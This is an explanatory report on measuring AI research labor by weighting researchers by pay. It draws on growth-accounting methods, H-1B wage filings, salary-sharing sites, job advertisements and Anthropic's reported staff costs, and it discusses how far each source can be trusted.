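# Compensation data as a measure of AI researcher quality and effective research labor

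## Why weight researchers by pay instead of counting them?

Economists who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often treat research as a kind of production. The inputs are people, computing power ("compute") and, increasingly, the work of AI systems themselves, and the outputs are better algorithms and more capable models. To estimate how much each input contributes to progress, economists need to measure all of them. They can measure compute by counting chips or arithmetic operations. Research labor has no such natural unit, so most studies settle for headcount, the number of people a lab employs.

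A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the scientist who invented the lab's main method. Weighting researchers by pay could correct for this, because labs set pay for each person and some of those figures become public. This approach adapts an old idea from the measurement of economic growth, and it requires one strong assumption about how pay relates to work.

### Where the headcount enters

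In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. One of the paper's two conditions for this is that AI efficiency (research output per unit of compute, on tasks AI can already do) grows faster than the research inputs behind it. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research inputs by 0.86 (a factor of about 2.4), so the ratio is 1.07, just above the required 1. The 0.86 comes from staff counts at the leading labs. Because the ratio is so close to 1, a modest error in the growth of labor could change whether the condition is met. In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth of research inputs is the second-largest source of uncertainty, after efficiency progress.

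Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how readily labs can replace researchers with compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their staff numbers come from PitchBook, a commercial database that does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, and they list "homogeneous, non-quality differentiated labor" as a limitation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year. They warn that such figures do not necessarily match the number of researchers, and ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority and job type.

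Headcount is still useful for measuring growth. If a lab doubles its staff and keeps the same mix of strong and weak researchers, headcount gives the wrong level of effective research labor but the right growth rate. Whitfill and Wu rely on a similar argument when they say that mixing research staff with other staff does not bias their results as long as the ratio between the two stays constant. Headcount is misleading when the mix changes, or when it is used to compare groups with different mixes.

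### Effective labor and pay-weighted headcount

Ideally, these studies would measure effective labor, which counts each person in proportion to their contribution to research. The unit is one standard researcher, so a scientist who contributes as much as three standard researchers supplies three units. Whitfill and Wu use the phrase differently, to mean human headcount plus the number of AI copies able to do a researcher's job.

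Nobody observes contribution directly. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) reports that the best-paid researchers at leading labs earn more than ten times what most of their colleagues do, and its author knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality. Pay at least leaves records. Pay-weighted headcount uses them as a stand-in for contribution:

$$\text{Pay-weighted headcount} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

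Here $p_i$ is the yearly pay of person $i$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the pay of a reference worker, and the sum runs over all $N$ staff. Pay should mean total compensation, which includes base salary, bonuses, and the yearly value of any equity. Equity can make up most of the total at an AI lab.

A hypothetical lab has 90 researchers paid $1 million a year and 10 paid $10 million, so its headcount is 100. If a $1 million researcher counts as one unit of labor, the 90 supply 90 units and the 10 supply 100, giving a pay-weighted headcount of 190. By this measure, a tenth of the staff accounts for slightly more than half of the labor. Using a $10 million researcher as the unit would change the total from 190 to 19 but leave the ratio between any two researchers the same.

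A deeper objection applies to any sum of researchers, including one weighted by pay. Tadepalli points out that if research labor is a single stock, some number of freshman computer-science majors must together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, though the paper's own calibration still uses staff growth for research inputs. In the toy lab, pay weights change the exchange rate from one for one to ten for one, but the sum still assumes that ten of the $1 million researchers could replace one of the higher-paid ones.

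### How growth accounting weights workers

Weighting workers by pay comes from growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into a share explained by more inputs and a remainder called total factor productivity. Early studies found a very large remainder. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that most of it came from measuring the inputs badly. One error was to count an hour of work by a college graduate the same as an hour by someone with four years of schooling.

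Their remedy was to sort workers into groups, find the growth rate of hours in each group, and average those growth rates using each group's share of the total wage bill:

$$g_L = \sum_{j} v_j \, g_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{\text{pay of group } j}{\text{pay of all groups}}$$

When researchers are weighted by pay, a group's weight equals its share of the wage bill, however few people are in it. In the toy lab, the ten top researchers earn $100 million of the $190 million total, or 53 percent. If the lab doubles that group to 20 and changes nothing else, headcount rises by 10 percent and labor input by 53 percent. If it instead hires ten more ordinary researchers, headcount also rises by 10 percent, but labor input rises by only about 5 percent.

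Jorgenson and Griliches weighted men by the relative pay of others with similar schooling. In 1939 a man with at most four years of elementary school earned about half the average, and a man with four or more years of college earned nearly twice the average. Between 1940 and 1948 the share of men whose schooling ended with high school graduation rose by 7 percentage points, while the share who had stopped at about eighth grade fell by almost as much. Multiplying each group's change in share by its relative pay and adding the results gives a 6.45 percent rise in labor input per hour. From 1945 to 1965 this correction raised the measured growth of all inputs from 2.97 to 3.47 percent a year. It was the last of several corrections that together left almost no growth unexplained. Later economists doubted that better measurement could explain so much growth, but they kept the weighting by pay.

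The US government now does the calculation every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into 192 groups by age, sex, education and whether they are self-employed, according to its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook. It weights the growth of each group's hours by the group's share of wages, averaged over the two years being compared. It then subtracts the growth of unweighted hours from the growth of this weighted total. The difference is the growth of labor composition, an index that tracks shifts in the mix of workers. The mix can change a lot over time. Between 2005 and 2021, the share of US workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 30 to 41 percent, according to the Bureau.

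The index usually moves little from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts 2025 growth in labor composition at 0.6 percent and growth in hours at 0.4 percent, in private business outside farming. The exception was 2020, when composition jumped by 2.8 percent because businesses shed less-skilled workers in the pandemic. It fell by 0.8 percent the next year as the economy reopened. The average could rise in 2020 without anyone becoming more skilled, and an AI lab that laid off its junior staff would show the same kind of jump.

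The Bureau's groups would be of little use inside such a lab, though. Suppose all the researchers in the toy lab have doctorates and are of the same sex and age band. They form a single group, so hiring ten more people at $10 million raises measured labor input by 10 percent, the same as the rise in headcount. Distinguishing these hires from other researchers requires grouping people by seniority or by pay itself, which is one reason the staff data that Cunningham and colleagues request would be valuable. Pay-weighted headcount is the limit of this approach, because it treats each person as a separate group.

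### Dividing spending by a wage

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, took a shorter route that needs no information about individuals. They wanted to know how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady pace, and in many of their cases the data they had were figures for research spending. So they divided the spending by a wage:

$$\text{Effective number of researchers} = \frac{R}{w}$$

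*R* is a year's spending on research and development, and *w* is the going wage for skilled workers, measured as the mean income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The OECD explains the ratio *R*/*w* as the number of scientists the whole research budget could hire, which is different from the number actually employed.

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers working to sustain it rose 18-fold while the pace of improvement held steady, so each effective researcher achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

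Bloom and colleagues see a case for using spending rather than a count of researchers. If an industry hires the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to *R*. Doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work and partly because the new recruits are weaker. One reason they give for not adjusting for this separately in their main results is that weaker recruits already count for less because they are paid less.

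To see when this method gives the same answer as pay-weighted headcount, suppose the toy lab spends $810 million on compute in addition to its $190 million payroll, and that the skilled wage in the wider economy is $100,000.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 90 + 10 | 100 |
| Pay-weighted headcount, $1 million reference | 90 × 1 + 10 × 10 | 190 |
| Payroll ÷ $1 million | 190 ÷ 1 | 190 |
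| Payroll ÷ outside skilled wage | 190 ÷ 0.1 | 1,900 |
| Payroll ÷ the lab's own average pay | 190 ÷ 1.9 | 100 |
| Payroll and compute ÷ $1 million | 1,000 ÷ 1 | 1,000 |

The two methods agree exactly if the budget consists only of pay and the wage in the denominator is the reference worker's pay. Using an outside wage of $100,000 instead makes every figure ten times larger, which is harmless if the same wage is used throughout. Dividing by the lab's own average pay returns the headcount, because highly paid researchers raise the payroll and the average by the same proportion. The wage therefore has to come from outside the lab or from a fixed kind of worker within it.

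The last row is the bigger difficulty for AI. Bloom and colleagues accept that research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, but argue that dividing by the wage still gives the right test of the growth theory they were testing. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training AI models, so dividing a lab's entire budget by a wage would give a researcher count that mostly reflects spending on chips.

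Cunningham and colleagues show how the two traditions fit together when compute is included. The first, Jorgenson and Griliches's method with compute added, averages the growth rates of human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. The second subtracts the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending, as Bloom and colleagues do with a single wage. In principle the two methods give the same answer, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not. If chip prices halved and the toy lab bought twice as many chips, its budget divided by the wage would stay at 1,000 even though it could run twice as many experiments. To measure labor alone, it is safer to leave out the chips and work from payroll.

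### The assumption about pay

These weights all depend on pay being proportional to marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more worker or hour of work. Jorgenson and Griliches assume that the ratio of two inputs' prices equals the rate at which one can replace the other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes perfectly competitive markets, in which each input earns the value of its marginal product.

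Relative pay matches relative contribution once no lab can gain by swapping researchers at their current pay. If a researcher paid $10 million contributed less than ten researchers paid $1 million each, a lab could get more research done for the same money by replacing that person with the ten. If the researcher contributed more than the ten, a rival lab could gain by offering somewhat more than $10 million.

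Weighting researchers by pay requires pay to be proportional to marginal product, but not equal to it. If a lab paid everyone half of what they bring in, the weights would be the same, because the half cancels when one person's pay is divided by another's. Bloom and colleagues allow for this kind of underpayment in their model. The weights are wrong when the ratio of pay to contribution differs between researchers, as it would if competition between labs raised pay at the top more than elsewhere.

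### Within a lab, between labs, between years

How closely pay must track researcher quality depends on the comparison, and evidence good enough for one comparison can be useless for another.

Pay could be used to estimate whether one senior scientist at a lab contributes as much as ten of the others. They all share an employer, and any equity they hold is in the same company, so many of the things that distort pay affect them alike and cancel out of the ratio. The estimate still depends on showing that differences in pay follow differences in contribution. That requires each person's pay record, not just a payroll total, and separate evidence about their work.

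A payroll total may be enough to compare labs, but the comparison needs a common yardstick. Imagine a second lab with 100 people exactly as able as those in the toy lab, all on half the pay. It has 95 units of labor measured against a $1 million reference worker, but 190 measured against its own ordinary researcher, who earns $500,000. The second figure is right only because the example assumes that the two staffs are equally good. An outsider who sees just the payrolls cannot tell whether a lab pays less for the same ability or has less able researchers. Evidence on what the same person would earn at each lab, for instance from researchers who move between them, would help distinguish the two. The comparison also needs the same definition of research staff at both labs, which the PitchBook numbers leave unspecified.

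Most studies of AI progress need to compare years, and any error that stays constant drops out of the growth rate. But these comparisons require knowing how pay has changed for researchers of the same quality, because if the market rate for the same people doubles, the payroll doubles without any more research being done. Bloom and colleagues face a mild form of this problem because they use the average income of college graduates as the wage. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, so this average may have risen more slowly than pay for equally able people. Their effective number of researchers would then grow too fast. They got similar results when they used national income per person instead.

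Where one draws the boundary of the field also matters a good deal. The 18-fold rise behind Moore's Law becomes 8-fold or 26-fold under other rules for which spending counts, and 347-fold for Intel alone, which accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for AI, where too narrow a boundary leaves out neighboring fields that also drive progress and too wide a one overcounts the labor. One of the two figures behind Tadepalli's 0.86 is the growth of OpenAI's staff. A young company can grow that fast by hiring people who were already doing AI research elsewhere, in which case the field gains much less labor than the company does.

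## What do H-1B filings and salary-sharing sites record?

AI labs rarely publish what they pay individual researchers, but US immigration law requires them to disclose part of it. The H-1B visa lets an employer hire a foreign professional for a job that normally requires at least a bachelor's degree. Before petitioning for the visa, the employer must file a labor condition application (LCA) with the wage and place of work. The Department of Labor releases data from these forms every quarter, and most public figures for base pay at OpenAI and Anthropic come from this data.

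Employees also report their own pay on sites such as Levels.fyi and Glassdoor, and the labs list pay ranges in job ads. The sources cover different people and different parts of pay. An engineer at Anthropic can seem to earn $215,000 in one source and about $760,000 in another.

### What the form contains

The table shows the main entries on a form that OpenAI filed in June 2025 for a research job. They come from *Member of Technical Staff (Research & AI Systems) at OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page on H1B Salary Data, a website that republishes the Department's files.

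| Field | OpenAI's entry |
|---|---|
| Job title | Member of Technical Staff (Research & AI Systems) |
| Occupation code | 15-1221, Computer and Information Research Scientists |
| Worksite | San Francisco |
| Period | July 8, 2025 to July 7, 2028 |
| Wage | $405,000 to $510,000 |
| Prevailing wage | $179,837 |
| Wage level | II |

Employers use their own job titles in the filings, according to the instructions in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Form ETA-9035CP*. OpenAI and Anthropic call much of their technical staff "member of technical staff", sometimes with a specialty in parentheses, so the title often doesn't distinguish researchers from engineers or managers. Even "research scientist" can mislead, since OpenAI's *People Research Scientist* advertises a job in human resources.

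Employers choose the closest match from a standard government list of occupation codes, and they seem to choose differently. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) counted LCAs for new jobs in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to June 2025). Research scientists made up 16.5 percent of the total at Meta, 4.4 percent at Google and 0.8 percent at Microsoft, although Microsoft has a large research division. Selecting researchers by occupation code would therefore find 295 at Meta and ten at Microsoft.

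The prevailing wage is the average for the occupation in the local area, usually from a government survey. eCFR's *What is the first LCA requirement, regarding wages?* requires the employer to pay at least the prevailing wage or its own "actual wage", whichever is higher. The actual wage is what the employer pays other people with similar experience and qualifications in the same job. If OpenAI follows this rule, the base salary of an H-1B researcher is also a fair guide to the base salary of comparable American colleagues. The rule has less effect on the pay of top researchers, who may have no comparable colleagues, because the actual wage is then whatever the employer pays the visa holder.

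The wage floor depends on the job's wage level, which runs from I to IV and rises with the experience and responsibility required. Level I sits near the 17th percentile of local wages for the occupation and level II near the 34th, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2026), which campaigns for less immigration. OpenAI offered more than twice the prevailing wage for a level II job, so the level is a poor guide to pay at a leading lab. In other fields the floor is closer to actual pay. Tufts University offers a postdoctoral biologist $69,500 against a prevailing wage of $68,453 on a 2026 U.S. Department of Labor form, the *Labor Condition Application for Nonimmigrant Workers*.

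Employers also enter the number of positions, since one form can cover many workers with the same job title and visa type. They divide these positions among six categories, including new employment, renewals, changes of employer and amendments to earlier petitions. The form has no field for the worker's name or years of experience, so nobody can link it to a publication record or use it to follow one person from lab to lab.

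### Why bonuses and equity are absent

Under the regulation, only cash earnings count toward the required wage. A future bonus counts if the employer guarantees it, but not if it depends on something like the year's profits. Stock options fall under benefits, like paid vacations and health insurance. The employer must offer them to visa holders on the same terms as to US workers, but does not have to state their value on the form.

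An LCA therefore records base salary, which understates the pay differences that pay weights depend on. Suppose the 90 ordinary researchers in the previous section's toy lab have a base salary of $400,000 and the ten top researchers have one of $700,000. Weighted by base salary, each top researcher counts as 1.75 ordinary researchers instead of ten, and the lab has 107.5 units of labor instead of 190, only slightly more than its headcount of 100.

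### Why a certified form is not a researcher

The Department certifies an LCA within seven working days if the form is complete and has no obvious inaccuracies. The Department states on the form that it does not guarantee the form's accuracy. The employer must then petition the immigration service, and most companies seeking a new visa must first win a lottery. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. The law firm Fredrikson reports that employers had filled both quotas for fiscal 2027 by July 2026. The certified form stays in the data even if the worker loses the lottery, turns down the job or never arrives.

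The U.S. Department of Labor certified 409,668 applications between October 2025 and June 2026, according to its *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026). That is nearly five times the yearly H-1B quota. Some of the excess comes from renewals, job changes and exempt employers such as universities. Much of it may come from applications that never resulted in a hire.

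The number of surplus forms also varies between companies. The Foundation's figures imply that Google obtained about 4,000 certifications for new jobs in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, but it had only 1,050 approved petitions for initial employment in the whole year. Microsoft obtained about 1,240 certifications and had 1,394 approvals. Google was therefore hiring fewer foreign workers than Microsoft, even though it had more than three times as many certified LCAs.

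Counting positions instead of forms makes this worse. The Department's first-quarter edition of the same statistics shows 163,306 certified positions for October to December 2025. *H-1B Wage Analytics*, a private tabulation of the same quarter, gives 206,730, probably because it counts some forms once for each worksite. It attributes 29,882 of them to the chipmaker Qualcomm. Qualcomm is not on the Foundation's list of the 25 employers with the most new approvals in fiscal 2025, where the last employer has 303 approvals.

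Anthropic seems to file in bulk too. On December 9, 2025, it submitted an LCA for a research engineer on the E-3 visa, which is for Australians, at $215,000 to $500,000, according to H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $215,000*. That day it submitted another on the H-1B1 visa for Chileans, with the same pay range and start date. Anthropic was probably preparing forms for people it had not yet hired. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC*, a page from an immigration services company, shows 156 applications in 2025 covering more than 600 positions, including 62 for recruiters and 62 for finance and strategy staff.

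The filings also leave out some researchers. Citizens and permanent residents never appear, and leading scientists can use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which requires no LCA. Researchers with the strongest records are the most likely to qualify for it. Coverage should be better among younger researchers, since international students make up 80 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities, according to the Foundation.

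### The latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic

Business Insider analyzed the Department's files for January to March, the second quarter of the fiscal year. OpenAI's certified applications rose from 20 in 2025 to 63 in 2026 and Anthropic's from 10 to 59, according to Business Today. Nvidia's rose from 641 to 765. Filings fell by 64 percent at Google, 30 percent at Amazon, 20 percent at Microsoft and 3 percent at Meta. Fortune (2026) found the same growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in its own analysis. Both outlets used the same federal files, so their agreement is mainly a check on the arithmetic.

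Filings vary widely from quarter to quarter. Meta's had fallen by roughly half in the quarter before, according to EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires*. The growth in filings at OpenAI and Anthropic is also a poor guide to the growth of their research staff, because the labs hire for many other jobs and a company with 10 filings needs only 50 more to reach six times as many.

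Business Insider found base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists, as Shibu (2026) reports in *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*. The medians in the table below come from Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* and *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries*.

| Lab and job title | Positions | Median base salary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research scientist | 188 | $360,000 | $178,006 to $685,000 |
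| OpenAI, research engineer | 84 | $335,000 | $210,000 to $530,000 |
| Anthropic, member of technical staff | 223 | $315,000 | $155,605 to $600,000 |
| Anthropic, research engineer | 63 | $215,000 | $125,528 to $690,000 |

Anthropic's filings have no separate title for research scientists, who presumably fall under "member of technical staff". Ellis dates the OpenAI figures to 2026, but they cover about 1,800 positions, which seems too many for some 60 applications a quarter. The figures may pool several years, so the $360,000 median is best read as a rough figure for a typical OpenAI research scientist on a visa.

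The top of the range has risen quickly. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) lists the highest base salaries in the filings in July 2025 as $530,000 at OpenAI and $690,000 at Anthropic. By June 2026, Business Insider had found two members of Anthropic's technical staff with base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (Shopifreaks, 2026). Their job title does not show whether they are researchers or executives. A higher maximum also does not prove that pay for the same work has doubled, since a larger number of filings is more likely to include an unusually high salary.

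### Why averages from the same files disagree

The table above may misstate how much more OpenAI pays research engineers than Anthropic does. It shows a gap of $120,000 a year, but Anthropic's median of $215,000 is exactly the bottom of the pay range on its December forms. Those forms allowed pay up to $500,000, and if each covered many positions, they could account for most of the 63 positions. The median would then be the minimum Anthropic entered on a few forms, not a typical engineer's salary.

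When a filing gives a salary range, H1B Salary Data uses the bottom of the range, while MyVisaJobs' *2026 Hiring Signals by Occupation* uses the midpoint. The range in H1B Salary Data's *Research Operations at Anthropic, PBC $125,000* is $125,000 to $500,000, so for the same form H1B Salary Data would record a salary of $125,000 and MyVisaJobs would record $312,500.

America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at Anthropic, PBC* reports an average of $167,033 for 50 filings in 2026, far below Ellis's median of $280,000 for the company. Forty-nine of the filings are at wage level III, the level on the December forms. The three for research scientists average exactly $215,000. The bulk forms probably pulled the overall average down. They probably also explain why the site lists 50 filings when Business Insider's figures imply only about 20 for October to December, since Business Insider appears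 to count only H-1B applications.

Small samples make averages unreliable even without bulk forms. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists 63 filings with an average salary of $299,030. Only three carry the code for research scientists, and they average $333,466. One more filing at $685,000 would raise that average to about $421,000. The four mechanical engineers average $443,750, so weighting labor by these figures would count one mechanical engineer as 1.3 research scientists.

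Changes in the mix of jobs can also hide or create a trend in pay. The median base salary at OpenAI was $310,000 in both 2024 and 2025, according to H1B Salary Data's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC* and its 2025 counterpart. In 2024 the two largest groups were general members of technical staff, who averaged $357,211, and staff in research and AI systems, who averaged $390,833. In 2025 the largest group was software engineers, who averaged $271,563. Pay could have risen in every job while the overall median stayed flat. Comparing a single job title avoids this problem but leaves few records. The average for research engineers fell from $360,625 to $324,000, based on 16 records in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The highest salary in the data rose from $530,000 to $685,000 over the same period.

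### How policy changes the data

In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people living abroad. Spread over three years, the fee adds about 9 percent to the salary cost of a research scientist on $360,000 and about 30 percent to that of a recruiter on $113,000. If a lab responds by sponsoring fewer recruiters, the average pay in its filings will rise without anyone getting a raise. The recruiter Raghu Shivakumar told Business Insider that for top AI firms the fee was "a rounding error" next to the cost of missing the right researcher. That would help explain why filings rose at the labs and fell at most of the larger companies, even if the best people did not change their minds about where they wanted to work.

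Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas on June 8, 2026, in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On July 24, an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). It found that the administration had not shown it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). A court in Washington, D.C. had taken the opposite view, and the fee was due to expire in September 2026, according to a news summary by AllMind AI. The fee applied in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 but not in the same quarter of 2025, so Business Insider's comparison cannot separate the fee's effect from any change in hiring.

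The lottery also changed, and now gives a registration four chances if the wage offer is at level IV, three at level III, two at level II and one at level I, as the immigration firm Envoy Global explains. If equal numbers of candidates had offers of $150,000 at level I and $350,000 at level IV, and only a small share of them could get visas, an even lottery would select winners who earn $250,000 on average. The new weights would raise that average to about $310,000 with the same candidates.

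Employers will also adapt. Economist Sneha Puri of the Indeed Hiring Lab told Business Insider that companies may be less willing to sponsor a new graduate who has poor odds in the lottery. An employer could also improve a candidate's odds without changing total compensation by raising base salary and cutting the equity grant by the same amount. Lottery applications fell from 343,981 to 211,600 in a year, partly because some employers did not enter while they waited to see how the rules would work.

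The floor may also move, because the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed new rules for calculating prevailing wages in March 2026. The Department expects them to raise wages by about $14,000 per worker on average, and by more in entry-level and mid-level jobs, according to Mondaq. Research scientists at OpenAI earn so much more than the floor that the change would hardly affect them, but some of Anthropic's ranges start at or just above it. The range in H1B Salary Data's *Member of Compute Capacity Strategy and Operations Team at Anthropic, PBC $150,405* starts exactly at the prevailing wage, and the range in its *Finance & Strategy at Anthropic, PBC $153,000* starts less than $1,000 above it. A higher floor would raise the bottom of such ranges, and sites that record the bottom would show a pay rise.

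The time of year also affects these counts. More than half of the applications the Department certified between October 2025 and June 2026 came in the last three months, after the spring lottery, so press analyses of January to March miss the peak. AILA's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics* notes that the Department's files now run through June 2026. Anyone updating these counts should compare the same quarter in each year.

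### What people report on Levels.fyi and Glassdoor

Salary-sharing sites collect data on bonuses and equity, the largest gap in the visa data. Levels.fyi contributors enter an employer, job title, level, location and experience, and list base salary, bonus and stock separately. Some upload an offer letter or tax form as proof. Glassdoor gives visitors fuller access to its pages in return for a salary report or review, and publishes statistical estimates alongside the raw reports.

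A document can prove that someone received a certain offer, but not that the contributors are a fair sample of the lab. People tend to visit these sites when weighing an offer or negotiating a raise, so recent recruits are probably over-represented. A well-known scientist has little to gain from looking up a typical salary and is easy to identify from a job title, a city and 15 years of experience.

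If each of the toy lab's 100 researchers has a one-in-ten chance of reporting their pay, a site will receive about ten reports. There is a 35 percent chance that none of them comes from the ten people on $10 million, in which case the site would show average pay of $1 million when the true average is $1.9 million. If those ten are half as likely to report as everyone else, the chance of missing them all rises to 60 percent.

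Salary sites usually report the median, which doesn't show how much the best-paid people earn even when the data happen to include them. The median in the toy lab is $1 million however much its ten best-paid people earn. Pay-weighted headcount depends on the total wage bill, so it needs the mean. Multiplying the median by the number of staff and dividing by $1 million just returns the headcount of 100.

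Levels.fyi's *Anthropic Salaries* lists total compensation in March 2026 from $198,588 for trust and safety staff to $759,413 for software engineers. These appear to be typical figures for each job rather than the lowest and highest individual reports. The two Anthropic employees with base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million earn more, before any other compensation, than the site's total for software engineers, the best-paid job it lists.

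The usual way to convert equity into yearly pay is to divide a grant by the number of years over which the employee earns it. A $2 million grant over four years adds $500,000 a year. At a private company, the contributor must also decide what a share is worth, which depends heavily on the date. Two equally able colleagues who joined a year apart may report very different pay because the company's valuation rose in between.

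Levels.fyi lines up companies' career ladders so that a senior engineer at one firm can find the equivalent grade at another. This works well for large companies with many published grades, but less well for a lab where a recent hire and a research leader can both have the title "member of technical staff". Years of experience can stand in for a grade, but they are a weak measure of research ability.

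In *What Can We Learn from Online Wage Postings?* (2018), Karabarbounis and Pinto, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compared Glassdoor's data with official wage records that cover nearly all US jobs and with a long-running household survey. Some industries were over-represented on Glassdoor, but within an industry or region its wages were fairly close to those in the other sources. This is good evidence that most people do not invent their salaries. It is much weaker evidence about senior AI researchers, because a figure for one lab's top researchers may be based on two or three reports, compared with thousands for an industry average.

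Salary sources can also agree because they share data. Orbyt's *OpenAI Salaries* gives $326,000 for an AI research scientist, close to the medians from visa filings. But Orbyt lists LCAs among its sources, so the match adds little independent evidence.

### Pay ranges in job advertisements

California requires most employers to include a pay range in their job advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so the rule covers much of their hiring. The advertised ranges apply to citizens as well as the foreign workers covered by visa filings, and they do not depend on who chooses to report, as salary-sharing sites do.

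Posted pay ranges still leave out equity. In February 2026 OpenAI listed more than 450 open jobs in the United States, many with pay starting above $200,000 plus equity, according to Fortune (2026). Labs also post a range before they choose anyone, so it does not show how many people they hired or what they paid them within the range. Labs often approach the most sought-after researchers personally, and these researchers never answer an advertisement.

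Pay differences between jobs can reflect the task as much as the person. Anthropic pays $320,000 to $485,000 to engineers building its first custom chip and nearly $1 million to engineers who teach its models to design chips, according to *Anthropic Is Paying Nearly A Million Dollars Per Year To The Engineers* (NewMaxx, 2026). The second group may be twice as able, but Anthropic may also expect to earn more from better models than from one chip, and have to outbid other AI labs for the people who can improve them.

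### Which comparisons these sources can support

None of these sources can show how much more one researcher contributes than another at the same lab. Visa filings give individual base salaries, but in Business Insider's figures, OpenAI's best-paid research scientist earns only about 2.8 times as much as its worst-paid, much less than the tenfold gap Epoch AI reports. Salary sites include equity but have too few entries at the top of the pay range. The filings can supply a reference worker. A research scientist with a base salary of $360,000 is a reasonable starting point, provided a typical equity grant is added.

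Visa filings are useful for comparing labs because every employer completes the same form. The safest comparison would use only forms that cover one position and list a single wage, matched by job and city. This would exclude bulk forms and wide pay ranges, which account for much of the apparent gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms record only base salary, however, so a lab that pays mostly in equity would appear to employ weaker researchers. Levels.fyi is the better source here for ordinary engineers and researchers, because contributors report total compensation in one format. Researchers who move between labs would help show whether a higher-paying lab has better people. The LCA has a "change in employer" category for them, but it doesn't include their names or previous pay.

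Visa filings are most useful for comparing years, as a rough price index for research labor. An analyst would follow base pay for the same job titles in the same city and average the changes with fixed weights, so that hiring more recruiters or designers would not change the result. With only 10 or 16 records for a title at one lab, the analyst would have to pool several labs. The index should adjust only spending on base salaries. Suppose a lab's researchers and their quality stay the same while their base salaries rise by 10 percent and their total compensation doubles. Dividing the growth of total payroll by the growth of base pay would wrongly show 82 percent more labor.

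Researchers could check that index against advertised salary ranges, since the lottery and the visa fee do not affect them directly. If a lab advertises a research job in successive years with the same duties and requirements, the advertisements show how much the base salary has changed.

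## What do company accounts and tax records show about researchers' pay?

Visa filings omit equity, and salary-sharing sites cover only people who choose to report their pay. Company accounts give the full cost of a company's staff, which at Anthropic includes equity, but they combine everyone from leading scientists to recruiters into a single total. The US Census Bureau holds earnings records for individuals, which economists recently used to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. However, their data end in 2021, and confidentiality rules limit what they can publish about small groups.

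### From a staff bill to an average

Average pay is the staff cost for a period divided by the number of staff. The best current example comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts employee compensation in the third quarter at $1.7 billion, or $106,920 per employee per month. Dividing $1.7 billion by three months' pay at that rate gives 5,300 employees, which matches the September 30 headcount in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Over a full year, the same rate would come to $1.28 million per employee.

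The $1.7 billion covers wages, bonuses, benefits, the employer's payroll taxes and $1.1 billion of stock-based compensation expense, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives a more exact figure for the equity, $1.07 billion. The rest comes to about $630 million, or roughly $475,000 per employee at an annual rate. This is plausible next to the $315,000 median base salary in the visa filings for Anthropic's technical staff, since it also includes bonuses, benefits and taxes.

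This calculation uses the number of staff on the last day of the quarter, but someone hired in mid-September added only two weeks of pay. It therefore understates the cost per employee at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, which had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If its staff grew at a steady rate from then on, it averaged about 4,700 employees during the third quarter, and the yearly cost per employee was $1.45 million.

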